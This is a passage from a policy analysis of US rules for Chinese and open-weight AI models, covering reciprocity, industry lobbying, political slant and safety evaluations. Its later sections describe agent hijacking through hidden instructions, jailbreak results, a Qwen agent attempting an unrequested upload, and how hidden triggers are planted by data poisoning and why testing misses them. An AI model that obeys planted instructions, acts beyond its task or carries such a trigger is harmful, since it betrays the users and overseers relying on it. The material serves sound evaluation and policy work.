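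Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the new version the least prescriptive of three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Of the other two, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases.

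The published descriptions do not make clear whether these two bills would cover foreign developers. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss foreign or open-weight developers, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers only to "frontier labs". Before introducing his bill, however, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies should be "a requirement of all companies".

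Schiff's licence would be easier to apply to a foreign model than the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators. Officials could treat any unapproved model as barred from the American market, but Beijing is unlikely to admit American evaluators to Z.ai's offices. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, but a victim who won in an American court might never collect from a company in China.

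### Reciprocity

Governments that restrict foreign models usually have domestic companies that sell abroad. If Washington bars Chinese models because of their origin, other governments can do the same to American models. If it instead bars any model that fails a published test, it can ask other governments to admit American models that pass. American developers have a lot at stake because they sell access to foreign customers.

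China already restricts American models. According to MacCarthy, it has approved none for use in the country, and its authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's products, citing flaws that they said allowed American surveillance. But American companies also officially refuse Chinese customers, and Beijing has long tolerated researchers who reach the models through foreign proxies.

Allies restrict American models too. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month.

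Supporters of origin-based rules can use the Chinese example to argue the opposite. If China admits no American models, the United States has little to lose there, and equal treatment would mean shutting out Chinese models too. This argument is hard to fault as it applies to China, but it does not address countries such as India or Brazil, which have to decide how far to depend on either side.

Those countries learned in June 2026 that Washington could cut off Anthropic's models overnight. The Commerce Department withdrew its order by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Unlike the June order, a published test would give foreign customers some idea of when they might lose access.

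### When a developer refuses the test

A rule that applies equally to every model still has to address developers that refuse to comply. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep their models off the market. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models for government testing before anyone could buy or use them. Hawley had earlier proposed a measure aimed specifically at Chinese AI. If every Chinese developer refused the tests, his two proposals would keep out mostly the same advanced models.

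Italy has applied the same rules to American and Chinese models, though under privacy law. OpenAI changed its disclosures and controls after the regulator's 2023 order, and the regulator let ChatGPT return. In January 2025 the same regulator questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated with the regulator and its service returned. Applying the same rules to every model can therefore still lead to a ban on a Chinese product, but the developer can avoid or end the ban by complying, which it could not do under a rule based on origin.

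Chinese developers are used to official checks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes extensive vetting of training data and models before release, and calls China's AI rules the most burdensome in the world. But developers may be unwilling to give the same material to the US government, and Beijing could forbid it. American companies might hesitate to show their models to Chinese testers for similar reasons.

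A developer's refusal to cooperate matters less if its model is open-weight, because testers can download the weights without permission. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way. A government could measure Kimi K3's hacking skill whether or not Moonshot agreed, and then tell American hosts whether they may offer it. But testers who download a model still can't inspect how its developer trained it or make the developer report accidents. The more a law relies on inspections and accident reports, the more it favours companies that the government's own officials can visit. A legislature could ban Chinese models without mentioning China by requiring every developer to admit resident American inspectors.

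### What an equal test can miss

Tests of a model's ability are poor at revealing intentions. MacCarthy's three categories of risk would not distinguish between two equally capable models if one had a hidden trigger planted on a government's orders. This is the best reason to still give some weight to a model's country of origin, though how much depends on how well origin predicts such tampering.

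Legislators could add a question asking every developer whether a government can secretly order it to change a model. The wording would be neutral, but if Remler is right about Chinese law, no Chinese company could give a satisfactory answer. The June order would also make the question awkward for American companies, at least with foreign buyers. An equal rule that takes account of state power starts to work like a rule based on origin.

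Safety tests can also come to include political requirements. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, describes this happening in China, which began requiring security assessments and registration for public AI services in 2023. Regulators designed the process as a light check but later withheld approval until a model's answers fit official ideology. A published standard and a right of appeal would make this harder elsewhere. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Commerce Secretary bears the burden of justifying an emergency order at an administrative hearing, and a court can then review the order.

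### Mixed schemes

Many governments combine the two approaches, with common rules for the general market and origin-based rules for their own systems. The AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, so EU members can set their own rules for them. The Czech government barred DeepSeek's products from its state administration in July 2025, but the company remained subject to the same AI Act rules as any other provider. The House chairmen's proposals for federal work and critical infrastructure follow the same pattern.

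The reasoning is sound where the government is the buyer. An army can reject a software supplier on reasonable doubt, without proving disloyalty, because a hidden flaw could kill people and other suppliers exist. A ban on everyone's use needs better evidence because it also restricts people who may face little danger. The Atlantic Council accepts that particular Chinese models raise legitimate questions but calls a categorical bar on Chinese models "imprudent and short-sighted". An article in Just Security warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

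The two zones are hard to keep apart because, as Remler points out, code can travel from a start-up to a defence contractor. The Just Security article reports that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Z.ai's models. A rule on which models the contractor itself runs would miss code that its suppliers wrote with those tools. The contractor would need to know how its suppliers wrote their code, or inspect all incoming code for flaws, whatever model produced it. Inspection is the better safeguard where there is money to do it properly, because it would also catch mistakes by American models and by people.

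Regulators could also base the rules on what a model is allowed to access or control. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. On that view, a power company might let any model that had passed the common tests summarise customers' complaints, but require a person's approval before any model, American or Chinese, could operate its switches.

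## The case for keeping foreign open-weight models available

Opponents of broad restrictions would keep foreign open-weight models available, whether the proposed rule is based on a model's country of origin or its capability. They accept that people can misuse these models, but argue that restrictions mainly burden users who obey the law and push other countries towards Chinese technology, without making anyone much safer.

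The case for keeping these models available became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and published its weights eleven days later. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, that the Trump administration was reportedly considering Entity List designations and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Neither had happened by the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of mid-October the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing.

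### The industry letter

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot released the weights, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published an open letter to American policymakers. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the full letter.

The letter's signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They favour narrow legal remedies for unlawful extraction through distillation over sweeping limits on the technique. The letter does not mention China, but it came out while Washington was weighing a ban on Chinese models, and the two subjects are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios'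 *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), sees "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a hosted service, which its provider can correct after an accident, but it suits published weights badly because copies will already be circulating by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm. The letter does not propose a level of hacking skill at which a developer should keep a model's weights private.

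Most of the signatories gain commercially from free models. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) lists chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds among the first 25. A company that downloads a free model still has to buy or rent hardware to run it. DoorDash, which had deployed 25 Chinese model families, signed later. So did Google and OpenAI, although both mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic, which had not signed, has the opposite interest because cheap open models compete with the hosted models it sells. These commercial interests don't make the letter wrong, but it gives no figures for its claims, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

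### What a local copy gives its user

The claim that a local copy keeps data from the developer is the easiest to defend, and even the House committees largely accept it. But the benefit depends on who owns the servers. Sharma reports that Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model alongside it. An Egyptian ministry that ran an open-weight model on rented Huawei servers would be trusting a company subject to the same Chinese intelligence law as DeepSeek.

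Supporters also argue that outsiders can examine open weights and fix the problems they find, as programmers do with open-source software. The comparison is weak because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, seeing what each instruction does, and the training data usually stays private. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, says that open weights let people run a model, but that trusting and improving it takes true open source. He applies this to both American and Chinese laboratories.

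The objection about inspection refutes the claim that openness makes a model trustworthy, but people with a downloaded copy can still test it as often as they like. Unlike customers of a hosted service, they can also be sure that the model they tested last month is the one they are running today.

They can also retrain the copy. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports more than 200,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Luong's count. It argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to afford to build a leading model, so they will adapt an open one to their own languages and laws. The number of derivatives is poor evidence of useful work, since a trivial variant counts as much as a national language model, but the argument about cost holds regardless of the number.

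### Who benefits from the low price

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models at roughly a fifth of the cost, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. The model appeared on 13 June 2026, the day after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign customers.

Open-weight models are cheap partly because any company with servers can offer them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that hosts such as Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks compete to sell access to the same model, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Developers of closed models don't face this competition over their own models.

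Usage figures suggest that many developers respond to the price. On 25 August open-weight models handled 54 per cent of the tokens passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that routes requests to different models, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026). The newspaper took the figure from Xinhua, another Chinese state outlet. A share of tokens also exaggerates a cheap product's share of the money. If open models cost a fifth as much per token as closed ones, 54 per cent of the tokens would account for only about 19 per cent of spending:

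0.54 × 1 ÷ (0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 5) ≈ 0.19

Small firms get most of this benefit through companies that host the models, because they can't run the largest ones themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory when stored at half a byte each. That is nearly ninety times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. An executive order aimed at hosts would therefore hurt a ten-person start-up more than a large company, which could download the weights and buy machines to run them.

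The usual objection is that the price is artificially low. The House committees describe Chinese developers running at heavy losses with state support, and a supplier that sells below cost may raise its prices once customers depend on it. This objection mostly fails for a model already published, because the host pays for chips and electricity, and the developer's losses do not change those costs. The objection is much stronger for the next model. Sharma reports that Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, so Moonshot can already take a share of what those hosts charge.

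### Attackers and their copies

Banks and software companies would obey a ban on Chinese models and delete their copies, while a criminal gang abroad would keep using the ones it had downloaded. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* similarly argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever rules American developers face. A ban would also take Chinese models away from some people who defend against cyberattacks, such as the staff at Hugging Face who turned to one after American models refused to help.

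This is a good argument against banning possession or use of a model that is already public, but a weaker one against rules for hosts. A small-time criminal is no more likely than a start-up to find 1.4 terabytes of suitable memory, so he also has to rent, and a host that checks its customers can refuse him. He may find a careless host in another country, but that takes time and puts him in one more company's records. The argument doesn't apply to holding back an unpublished model, because attackers do not have copies of it.

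### The Chinese objection

Chinese officials and state media present American restrictions as an attempt to protect market power. After Axios reported in July that the administration might ban Chinese models, the Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quoted the analyst Ma Jihua, who said Washington wanted to preserve its dominance and "reap outsized profits from its technological monopoly". Ma called American companies' use of Chinese models a natural market choice. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, added that restrictions would distort the American market and slow the country's technical progress. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, took a softer tone in March, saying that China encourages open source so that AI can become "an international public good".

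The newspaper also welcomed the industry letter. Su (2026), in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, took the letter as proof that American companies want openness while their government wants containment.

The charge about market power has some merit. A ban would remove the cheapest competitors of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and American customers would pay more as a result. But two of those three companies signed a letter against premature restrictions, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted that protection. Zhang, citing Axios, also reports that officials worried about innovation blocked the Commerce Department's draft rules against Chinese models in 2025, so the government was divided. Even if a ban were meant to protect American profits, the security risk could still be real.

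China's conduct weakens arguments that appeal to openness. Beijing has approved no American model for domestic use. Webster points out that Xi Jinping called in July for the world to "encourage open source", then turned in the same speech to keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese regulations give the two aims equal weight, so Beijing's support for open release may not last.

### Influence in third countries

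Sharma argues that both those in Washington who would ban Chinese open-weight models and those who would welcome them pay too much attention to the weights. They rarely ask why other governments adopt these models or what else those governments buy alongside them.

Her precedent is telecoms in Ethiopia. In 2006 ZTE offered the country a national network with $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit and no demand that it liberalise its economy. Western lenders offered nothing comparable. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. Ethiopia also took on more than a decade of repayments and lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. The deal was reasonable for a government with few choices, but expensive to get out of.

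Sharma sees the same pattern forming around AI. The weights are free, but a ministry also needs chips, data centres and trained staff, and Chinese companies supply all of these. Alibaba uses Qwen to draw customers to its cloud business. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. If engineers learn on these systems and governments build on them, each new model from the same supplier becomes easier to adopt than a rival's.

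Malaysia's experience weakens the claim that open weights make a country independent, because a government in its position depends on China for the technology and on the United States for permission to use it. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

The argument is weaker as a forecast of lasting Chinese control, and Sharma gives much of the evidence against it. Moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days. The main regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately mix Chinese and American base models, and many African projects already run on American clouds. She calls today's dependence shallow and proposes watching whether the mixing stops.

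The main reason not to wait too long is the cost of later removal. The American programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment began with $1.9 billion, grew to about $5 billion and is still unfinished after six years. Sharma agrees that the comparison fails for model weights, but it holds better for the data centres and contracts around them. A ban on Qwen in Ohio would not affect those data centres or contracts. It might even confirm the impression that American suppliers are unreliable, which Washington gave by capping other countries' access to AI chips in January 2025 and dropping the rule by May.

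### Building open models at home

Sharma proposes that the United States make a better offer of its own, with open models worth using and affordable computing power and finance. Many opponents of restrictions want something similar. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority because otherwise it will leave the field to China.

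Congress has taken a small step in this direction. Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, and a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by his office, the bill would require the Commerce Department to identify what stops people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those barriers. The department would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks to data, supply chains and national security, including censorship and weak safeguards, and publish how they compare with American models on cost and performance.

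Evans's summary includes no ban on foreign models and no money for building American ones, although the signatories' main requests in July included computing power. The bill is also far from becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards, because officials would promote American models but publicise the risks only of adversaries' models. The criticism has some merit. The government would tell American buyers how easily someone can remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3, but might not tell them the same about an open model from Meta. Publishing the same tests for both would answer the complaint and give buyers better information.

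The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade with American laboratories, which want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute believes developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and unpredictable.

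The drawback of publishing a model is that rivals can easily distil it. They need no false accounts to query a copy on their own servers, and the American developer would never see the traffic. A laboratory would probably release only models well behind its best, and it would withhold any that showed dangerous hacking skills in the risk evaluation. The released models could still replace Qwen in customer service, where most companies need low cost more than the highest ability. They would be less likely to win over users who want the strongest open model available if Chinese developers kept publishing theirs.

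American open models would reduce dependence on China and the risk of a hidden trigger planted on Beijing's orders. They would do little to prevent cyberattacks and might enable more of them, since attackers can strip the safeguards from American open models too.

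## Whether a model's country of origin predicts hidden dangers

People who call Chinese models dangerous may mean that the models send data to China, that they repeat the Communist Party's views, that they will help almost anyone commit a crime, or that they contain a hidden trigger. These are separate problems with different evidence for each. For example, DeepSeek's app stores conversations in China, but that isn't evidence that anyone planted a trigger in DeepSeek's weights.

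### Data sent to the developer

Whether a user's data reaches China depends mainly on who runs the model. Data from DeepSeek's app does, according to the company's privacy policy. The app has also had security problems that any company could have, including the exposed database that Wiz found and, according to VentureBeat, vulnerabilities that the security firm NowSecure found in the iPhone version. But only companies under Chinese authority have to answer to the Chinese state for the data they store. For hosted services, the developer's country is therefore a good guide to the risk of Chinese state access to user data.

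A model's country of origin is a poor guide to hidden dangers once a company other than its developer runs it, as Amazon and Airbnb do with Chinese models. A rule based on where a service stores its data would cover DeepSeek's app, as well as an American start-up that kept its customers' records on servers in China, but not Airbnb's copies of Qwen.

An AI agent with an internet connection can send files by itself, no matter who hosts it. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere reported an incident involving Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model had been asked for a detection rule, a pattern that security software uses to spot attacks. Instead, it tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address, although its visible reasoning had ruled out using any tools. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection.

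Many people suspected a backdoor because the server was in Beijing. *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), by the security company Check Point, describes replaying the upload attempt 64 times. The destination varied between replays, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). Someone stealing data would need it to reach an address they control, so the variation suggests a confused agent more than a backdoor, though it does not rule one out. Blocking the connection stopped the upload, and would have worked equally well on an American model.

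### Political slant

A model's country of origin predicts its political slant better than it predicts anything else discussed in this section. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The size of the effect depends on the language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A company that tested Kimi only in English would miss most of the problem. That might not matter if it used the model only in English, but it would matter a good deal to a publisher in Taiwan.

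*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a newer test of whether models will help with influence campaigns, found a similar pattern. It included 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless requests but only 18 per cent of those involving the critical claims. For ten of the nineteen models tested, compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points. Safety scores that simply count refusals can mislead, because they treat refusing to discuss Tiananmen the same as refusing to spread propaganda.

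The slant is specific to China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1, and its answers differed from those of a comparison group of mostly Western models in all ten categories. On 100 questions about sensitive American politics, R1's answers did not stand out. But the version of R1 on Amazon's cloud did not stand out on the China questions either. Amazon's settings may explain this, but the result means that even political slant can differ between two services that offer the same model.

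At least some of the slant is in the models' weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models' internal activity and identifies a pattern in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it links to alignment with the Chinese government.

Slant can also interfere with practical work. For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the American defence contractor Booz Allen asked four Chinese models and one American model to build tools for US agencies. Many of the requests came in pairs, such as one for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and another for the same tool against Cozy Bear, a Russian one. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models did the tasks aimed at Russia and refused those aimed at China "in all cases". That can't be right, because the average refusal rates in its own chart go no higher than 80 per cent. The paired design is still a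 good one, because if a model helps against Russia but not against China, its refusals are plainly not about security work in general.

Chinese rules require models to reflect official values, so a model's origin predicts its slant. But this slant is hardly hidden, since anyone can find it in a few minutes by asking about Tiananmen Square, especially in Chinese.

### Weak safeguards

The best-known figures on safeguards come from the same DeepSeek evaluation. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks across several fields. It ran DeepSeek's weights locally rather than using the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

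One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while doing its job. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulated environment. The other test combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of these requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent.

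Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, took the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results are strong evidence about DeepSeek's 2025 models but weak evidence about foreign AI in general, because they cover only one company.

A model from a second Chinese company did much better less than a year later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

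GLM-5.2 did badly when a request sounded innocent. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit step by step without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the same gap in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

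These comparisons don't separate a model's nationality from whether its developer published the weights. In the GLM-5.2 safeguards tests, the American models were closed and ran with their providers' extra filters. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 ran without added filters, as they would on a user's own server. This fairly reflects what each customer gets, but CAISI names no American or European open-weight model in those tests, so they cannot show whether Chinese open models are worse than Western ones. The 2025 evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss, but CAISI's summary gives only combined figures for the American models.

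*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested many open models from different countries against various attacks, and their safety did not divide by nationality. The three safest families were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next from China's Alibaba, and Google's Gemma. The three weakest were Seed-OSS from China's ByteDance, the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and the models of France's Mistral. On this evidence, a European buyer who switched from Qwen3-Next to Mistral would get a less safe model.

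OpenAI's models allow an even cleaner comparison because they share a developer and differ only in how they were released. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that direct attacks succeeded against the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B 70 per cent of the time, and attacks hidden in outside material 32.8 per cent. Every closed model in the comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was substantially safer, even though another study found GPT-OSS to be the safest family of open models.

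CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were hijacked much more often than others, and the more capable ones were not always harder to hijack. How much effort a developer puts into safeguards seems to matter more than where it is based. A buyer who wants to know how well a model resists attack should test that model, which is much easier than testing for a hidden trigger.

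### Insecure code and sensitive prompts

A subtler worry is that a Chinese model might write worse code for people Beijing dislikes. The main source for this worry is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied only the description of the customer, for example "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, making 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code for security flaws. This grader identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

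With no description added, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. A Western open-weight model had a rate of 16 per cent, according to Lawfare, so R1 was not unusually careless to begin with. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is relative to the starting rate:

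(27.2 − 19) ÷ 19 ≈ 43 per cent

Each description received 250 answers. For Tibet, 68 were flawed where about 48 would have been normal, an absolute increase of about 8 percentage points. The other descriptions that stood out included Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Chance alone would make a few of the 121 descriptions look bad, but those few would not usually share a theme.

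R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted such requests. It often planned the whole answer in its reasoning and then declined. CrowdStrike had downloaded the weights and added no filters, so DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the refusals.

CrowdStrike suspects that the insecure code is a side effect of training R1 to follow the Party's line. That training may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things in general, which then affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike does not think DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

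*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by the researcher gersonkroiz, reports a failed attempt with a colleague to repeat the result. They compared two of the prominent trigger phrases with a control in four tests: a small version of CrowdStrike's own method, the same method with yes-or-no grading, a check of whether R1 got worse at programming in general, and 282 samples from an established security benchmark that uses a code scanner in place of a language model. None showed a noticeable difference.

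The effect remains unconfirmed, but this failure does not refute it. The first test used only 100 answers per phrase, so chance alone moves the gap between two rates by about 6 points either way, which could easily hide an 8-point effect. The larger benchmark test had a better chance of detecting it. In at least one version of the experiment, 85 per cent of the code was already vulnerable without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to make things worse. gersonkroiz also admits that neither of them had a security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details.

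In May 2026, Booz Allen looked for something similar in newer models. It told each model it was writing code for a US federal agency and measured how much a vulnerability score changed.

| Model | Developer | Change with a US government prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% |

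Only the Qwen figure is large, and results for the four Chinese models range from no change to more than double. Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. That leaves an average of about 200 per model, spread over eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the customer. The one American model was closed, so this test also could not separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. Booz Allen, which sells technology to the US government, recommends banning Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. It also says it saw no backdoors in the code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

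A later test gives the Qwen result some support. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-Coder's code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. This increase is much smaller than the earlier 130 per cent, but the two tests used different measures, so the figures are not directly comparable.

An innocent explanation is that models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, found that changing a single character can turn secure code into vulnerable code. This sensitivity could easily produce one alarming example, but it is less able to explain a consistent rise in vulnerable code over hundreds of answers, which is why large samples matter so much here.

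Western open models have had less of this kind of testing. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the user's demographic identity and found no systematic effect on the security of code from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B or Google's Gemini 2.5. But the number of flaws in GPT-OSS's code still ranged from 34 to 71 across identities. If that much variation can be noise, a 20 per cent rise in a smaller study is weak evidence. Nobody has yet tested, at CrowdStrike's scale, whether an American open model writes less secure code for an Iranian ministry or the Chinese army.

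The effect may also carry over to models from other countries. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model made by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. A buyer could reasonably call that model American or Chinese. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes research by the network equipment maker Cisco on how a country-of-origin label can obscure what a model has inherited from others.

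### How someone could plant a hidden trigger

A deliberate hidden trigger is a different problem. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data. They write examples in which a chosen phrase comes before the unwanted behaviour, then mix them with ordinary text. The model learns to produce that behaviour only when the phrase appears.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a small and almost constant number of poisoned examples could compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

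This both supports and weakens the case for rules based on origin. A developer acting on a government's orders could plant a trigger with almost no effort, since it controls the whole training process. But if a small, fixed number of examples is enough, an outsider could also poison an American model by putting text on websites from which its developer collects data, so Chinese intelligence could do this without a Chinese company. This would be harder for an outsider, because the developer may filter out the text or later train away the behaviour.

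Triggers can arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The resulting models passed standard tests of good behaviour but gave harmful answers when the prompt mentioned coding. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and with DeepSeek's V3.1. Finding a trigger in Qwen would therefore not be enough to show that anyone put it there.

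### Why ordinary tests miss triggers

Testers usually can't guess the phrase, so they depend on luck. Suppose that one prompt in a million contains the trigger. The probability that 10,000 random test prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. The testers would need roughly 693,000 prompts for an even chance and 3 million for a 95 per cent chance. They would also have to notice the misbehaviour when it came. That is easy if the model prints gibberish and hard if it leaves one subtle flaw in a thousand lines of code.

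An attacker can make a trigger far harder to find by using a phrase of several words. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose four words in order from a vocabulary of 50,000, and no practical amount of random testing would find one particular phrase among them. But an obscure phrase is also harder to use, because somebody has to get it into the victim's prompt. An agency that wanted to sabotage American defence software would find it more convenient to use words that already appear in its victims' prompts, such as the name of a military contractor, and testers can guess those. The best reason to repeat the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen experiments on a larger scale is that they test directly for the triggers that would be most useful to a hostile state.

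Heavy use would also set off the more common triggers. If a trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, Airbnb's Qwen assistant, which handles 80,000 exchanges a day, would receive it about every twelve days, though people at Airbnb might not notice.

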